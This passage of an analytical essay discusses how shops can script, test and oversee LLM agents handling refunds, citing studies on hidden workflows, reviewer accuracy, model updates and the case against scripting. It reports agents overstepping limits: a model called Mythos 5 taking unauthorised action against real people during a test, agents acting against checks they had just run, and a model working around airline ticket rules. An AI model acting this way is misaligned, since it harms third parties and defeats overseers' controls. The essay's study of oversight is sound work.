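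|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

No model completed more than four of the 50 tasks cleanly when it saw only the replies. The log helped, but an agent reads it after the change has happened. When asked to predict the changes in advance, even the best models almost never got the whole set right. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Experts also designed the tasks so that hidden workflows would matter, so the failure rates are higher than they would be in ordinary work. A new employee who didn't know the clearance rule could easily make the same mistake.

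Even a success code doesn't prove that an action worked. In the tests by Bechard and colleagues, an agent sent a request to what looked like the right address for acting as another user and received a success code, but nothing changed because the feature depended on data held in a web browser. On ERPNext, the setting `so_required=1` allowed invoices without sales orders, the opposite of what its name suggests. A planner with a world model based on the names of these functions would have been wrong about both.

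The refund agent can avoid much of this because it has only six tools to describe and can reread the records after every action. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents should also issue test actions to find out what triggers a workflow. Such a test has unknown effects on the live system, so a shop would do better to run it on a copy of the database, much as Tether runs commands on a copy of the files.

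None of this works on the open web, where other people own the systems, nobody can copy them, and a page can change between two visits. SHOP's soundness holds only if the world model is correct, so it guarantees very little there. A shield that allowed for every possible reaction from a website would block nearly every action. Designers of web agents therefore have to rely more on limiting what the agent can spend, send or delete, and less on predicting what its actions will cause.

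### Supervisor and executor read the instructions alike

Players who hear a play called have grown up with the game, and licensed reactor operators spend a long time learning what their procedures mean. A planner such as SHOP doesn't need this background because it compares symbols without interpreting them.

A language model interprets a rule according to what it learned from training examples that nobody at the shop has seen. The manager may take "inspect the return" to mean opening the parcel, while the agent looks at the customer's photograph and records the inspection as done. Asking the model to explain the rule would reveal some of these differences, but not what the model does in the middle of a long task.

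In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In the simulation, the model often went ahead even in cases where it answered, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Most of the other models tested showed the same inconsistency.

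Agents in the HANDBOOK.md runs showed a milder version of this when they carried out a required check and then acted against its result. An agent's correct explanation of a rule is therefore weak evidence that it will follow the rule. A shop should test the agent by giving it returns to process, including long and frustrating ones.

People also interpret instructions differently from one another. The two annotators in the study by Oota and colleagues often disagreed about whether an agent had followed its plan, and employees break rules they can recite. Leading models usually follow a policy that is short and familiar. If code enforces a rule, the model's interpretation matters much less, because a misreading leads to a refused call instead of a wrong payment.

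Words such as "worn", "reasonable" and "confirmed" remain a problem, because code can't easily check whether they apply. A shop could have the agent and several employees process the same 50 past returns in a test system and compare what they did. If the agent differs from the employees about as much as they differ from one another, it probably interprets these words well enough for those cases.

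### A person with judgement covers what the script omits

The expert systems of the 1980s needed a technician who could recognise a senseless request, because the program could use only what its designers had entered. Language models handle unexpected situations much better. In tests by Bechard and colleagues, the agent given the iPad order and a terminal first sent badly formatted data and then tried addresses that didn't exist. It corrected these errors by moving the data into a file and trying other addresses, and it placed the order. Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' planning problems when the names were scrambled. The comparison is indirect, because these tasks differ from the ones the old expert systems failed at, but a program limited to stored rules could not have done either.

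A model can therefore supply some of the judgement that a script leaves out. But a resourceful model may work around a prohibition as it would any other obstacle, so someone still has to decide which obstacles are deliberate. An agent that tries another address when the first fails may also look for another way to pay a refund after a check refuses it. Claude Opus 4.5 similarly found ways around the airline's ticket rules.

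Companies leave much of this to human reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, where 74% of them relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work and 68% let the agent take at most ten steps before a person intervened. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents while they run, because agents are flexible by design and nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions in advance.

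Experiments suggest that people often miss important errors in an agent's output. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any outward sign. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. They ran general checks that could not have exposed the defects, and some misread evidence of them. In an earlier study of 12 people, participants accepted plausible output without examining it closely and recognised the lapse only afterwards.

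*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence may even be harmful if it leads a manager to approve more cases with less care.

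A simple calculation shows how much depends on the reviewer. Suppose an agent handles a share $a$ of cases correctly, the cases sent for review contain a share $e$ of its errors, and reviewers catch and fix a share $c$ of the errors they see. If they never spoil a correct result, the share of cases that end correctly is

$$a + (1-a)\,e\,c$$

| Cases reviewed | Share of errors among them | Errors caught | Final accuracy when $a = 0.9$ |
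|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 90% |
| Half, chosen at random | 50% | All | 95% |
| The most doubtful fifth | 80% | All | 98% |
| The most doubtful fifth | 80% | Half | 94% |
| Every case | 100% | Half | 95% |

In this example, a reviewer who misses half the errors can't bring accuracy above 95%, however many cases the shop sends. But choosing the right cases can save reviewers a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but only 29.6% of the second's, presumably because the second system was better at identifying its doubtful answers.

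Reviewing a refund should be easier than reviewing a program, since the manager only has to compare a few facts with the records. A shop can measure how well this works by adding some deliberately wrong requests to the manager's queue, without letting them pay out, and counting how many the manager rejects.

People can also exercise their judgement before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) studied how software developers supervise agents. The developers set limits in advance and planned with the agent, as well as watching it work and reviewing the result. When code was hard to review, some treated passed tests as a guarantee that it was correct, which is risky if the tests are incomplete. Approving a playbook also sets limits in advance. A manager can spend an hour on one method without a customer waiting, and the decision then covers every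 return that uses it. For returns that no method fits, the shop again depends on someone noticing a problem.

### The approved component stays the same

A procedure manual changes only when someone edits it, and SHOP always returns the same plan for the same problem, so the people who approved them could rely on old tests. A company that uses a provider's language model may have to change versions when the provider withdraws the old one, and retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

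Models that look like close substitutes can behave very differently. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the July incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 repeated its unauthorised action in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. A feature that helps one version of a model can hurt another. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) gave agents seven practice mazes before a final one. The practice lowered GPT-5.5's scores. It raised GPT-5.6-sol's scores at one level of reasoning effort and had small, mixed effects at a higher level.

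A newer model can make a fix unnecessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end its work too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so engineers added restarts with an empty context. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and Anthropic removed the restarts from a system for building applications.

Testing a new version takes many runs if violations are rare. If the agent breaks a rule in a share $p$ of independent runs, the chance of seeing $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $p$, the shop needs enough clean runs to push this chance down to 5%:

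$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's violation rate is below 1% takes 299 test returns without a single violation, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. The test returns also have to resemble the real ones. After an update, the earlier results no longer count, though the same returns can be run again.

Code outside the model reduces this burden. A check that blocks refunds above the price works the same way whichever model sends the request, so its tests remain valid after a model update. But a more capable model may find a gap in the rules that its predecessor never tried, so the shop should repeat both its ordinary tests and its search for gaps with each new version.

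An agent that keeps notes can change without any update. Bechard and colleagues let an agent save what it learned, and it wrote 38 files of procedures and warnings. These files cut its average cost per task on ServiceNow by 44%, so an organization would be reluctant to forbid them. The organization could allow new notes only after someone has read them, or delete the notes before each round of tests and accept the extra cost.

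No company rewrites its returns policy whenever it hires a clerk, because a new clerk handles a small share of the returns and works beside people who know the job. A new model version, however, can take over every return on the same day and make the same mistake in all of them. The shop can imitate gradual hiring by giving the new version a few per cent of cases at first. It could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody else can change it, though that model would fall further behind the best ones each year.

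### The case against scripting capable models

Some engineers think the whole approach is a mistake. They draw on Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that general methods that use growing computing power tend to beat systems built on human knowledge. A script contains what its author knew about the task and the model's weaknesses at the time. As models improve, the script may force them to use worse methods than they would use without it.

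There is evidence for this. Vercel (2025), a software company, had built an agent that answers questions about company data, with specialised tools and carefully managed prompts. It deleted most of them and gave the model a single tool for running any command. The agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%, and it answered faster and in fewer steps. Bechard and colleagues found similar results on a much larger set of tasks. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, two agent programs with no MCP tools completed every run in the main test and cost between a fifth and a twenty-eighth as much as five widely used ones, though the programs differed in other ways. In the study by Oota and colleagues, holding agents strictly to a fixed plan lowered performance on web tasks by ten points.

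Workflows can hurt performance on easy tasks. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) compared a single agent with multi-agent workflows that a language model had generated, using the small model Qwen3-VL-8B. The single agent scored higher on questions about long documents (48.0% to 40.5%) and financial documents (38.0% to 33.0%). The workflows scored about 39 points higher on a harder set of tasks, which the researchers had designed to be difficult for one agent to solve alone.

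Anthropic's application-building system shows how this boundary can move. It originally made the model build one feature at a time and had another model test each one. With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineers could drop that structure. They kept the planning step, because without it the model built simpler applications, and they found the tester worth using only for work near the limit of what the model could do alone. Their first attempt at simplifying removed many parts at once, and they could not match the original performance or tell which parts had mattered, so they switched to removing one component at a time, which worked better.

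Supplied procedures still helped fairly recent models in Rodionov's experiments on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games. Even with GPT-5.6-sol, a general agent did worse than one with a procedure designed for these games. The general agent already had instructions on when to restart a failed game, but letting a small program do the restarting recovered about 34–60% of the gap. The models had the information but didn't use it reliably, although the program may also have helped by changing how much computing the agent did. Encouraging the agent to stop and report difficulties raised its scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points, even though no person answered the reports and a program only reminded it of the goal and let it continue.

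Most of this evidence concerns scripts that help a model complete a task, and such scripts probably lose value as models improve. The evidence bears less directly on rules that protect someone. Vercel's agent answers questions, and people can check or ignore a wrong answer more easily than a shop can recover a wrong refund. Bechard and colleagues scored whether the requested change existed, not whether the agent was allowed to make it. They also audited the agents' changes, however, and found that unintended ones were rare.

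Protective rules can also outlive their usefulness. Suppose a manager's approval costs the shop 3 in time and delay, a wrong refund costs 150, and the manager catches half of the wrong ones. Approval then pays for itself only if the agent gets more than 4% of these refunds wrong:

$$p \times 0.5 \times 150 > 3 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > 0.04$$

If the model errs in 1% of cases, the shop would lose money on the rule, which supports the critics. But the calculation treats the error rate $p$ as fixed. A customer who finds a message that reliably deceives the agent can reuse it and share it with others, so the error rate among large refunds could rise well above 4% before anyone at the shop reviews one.
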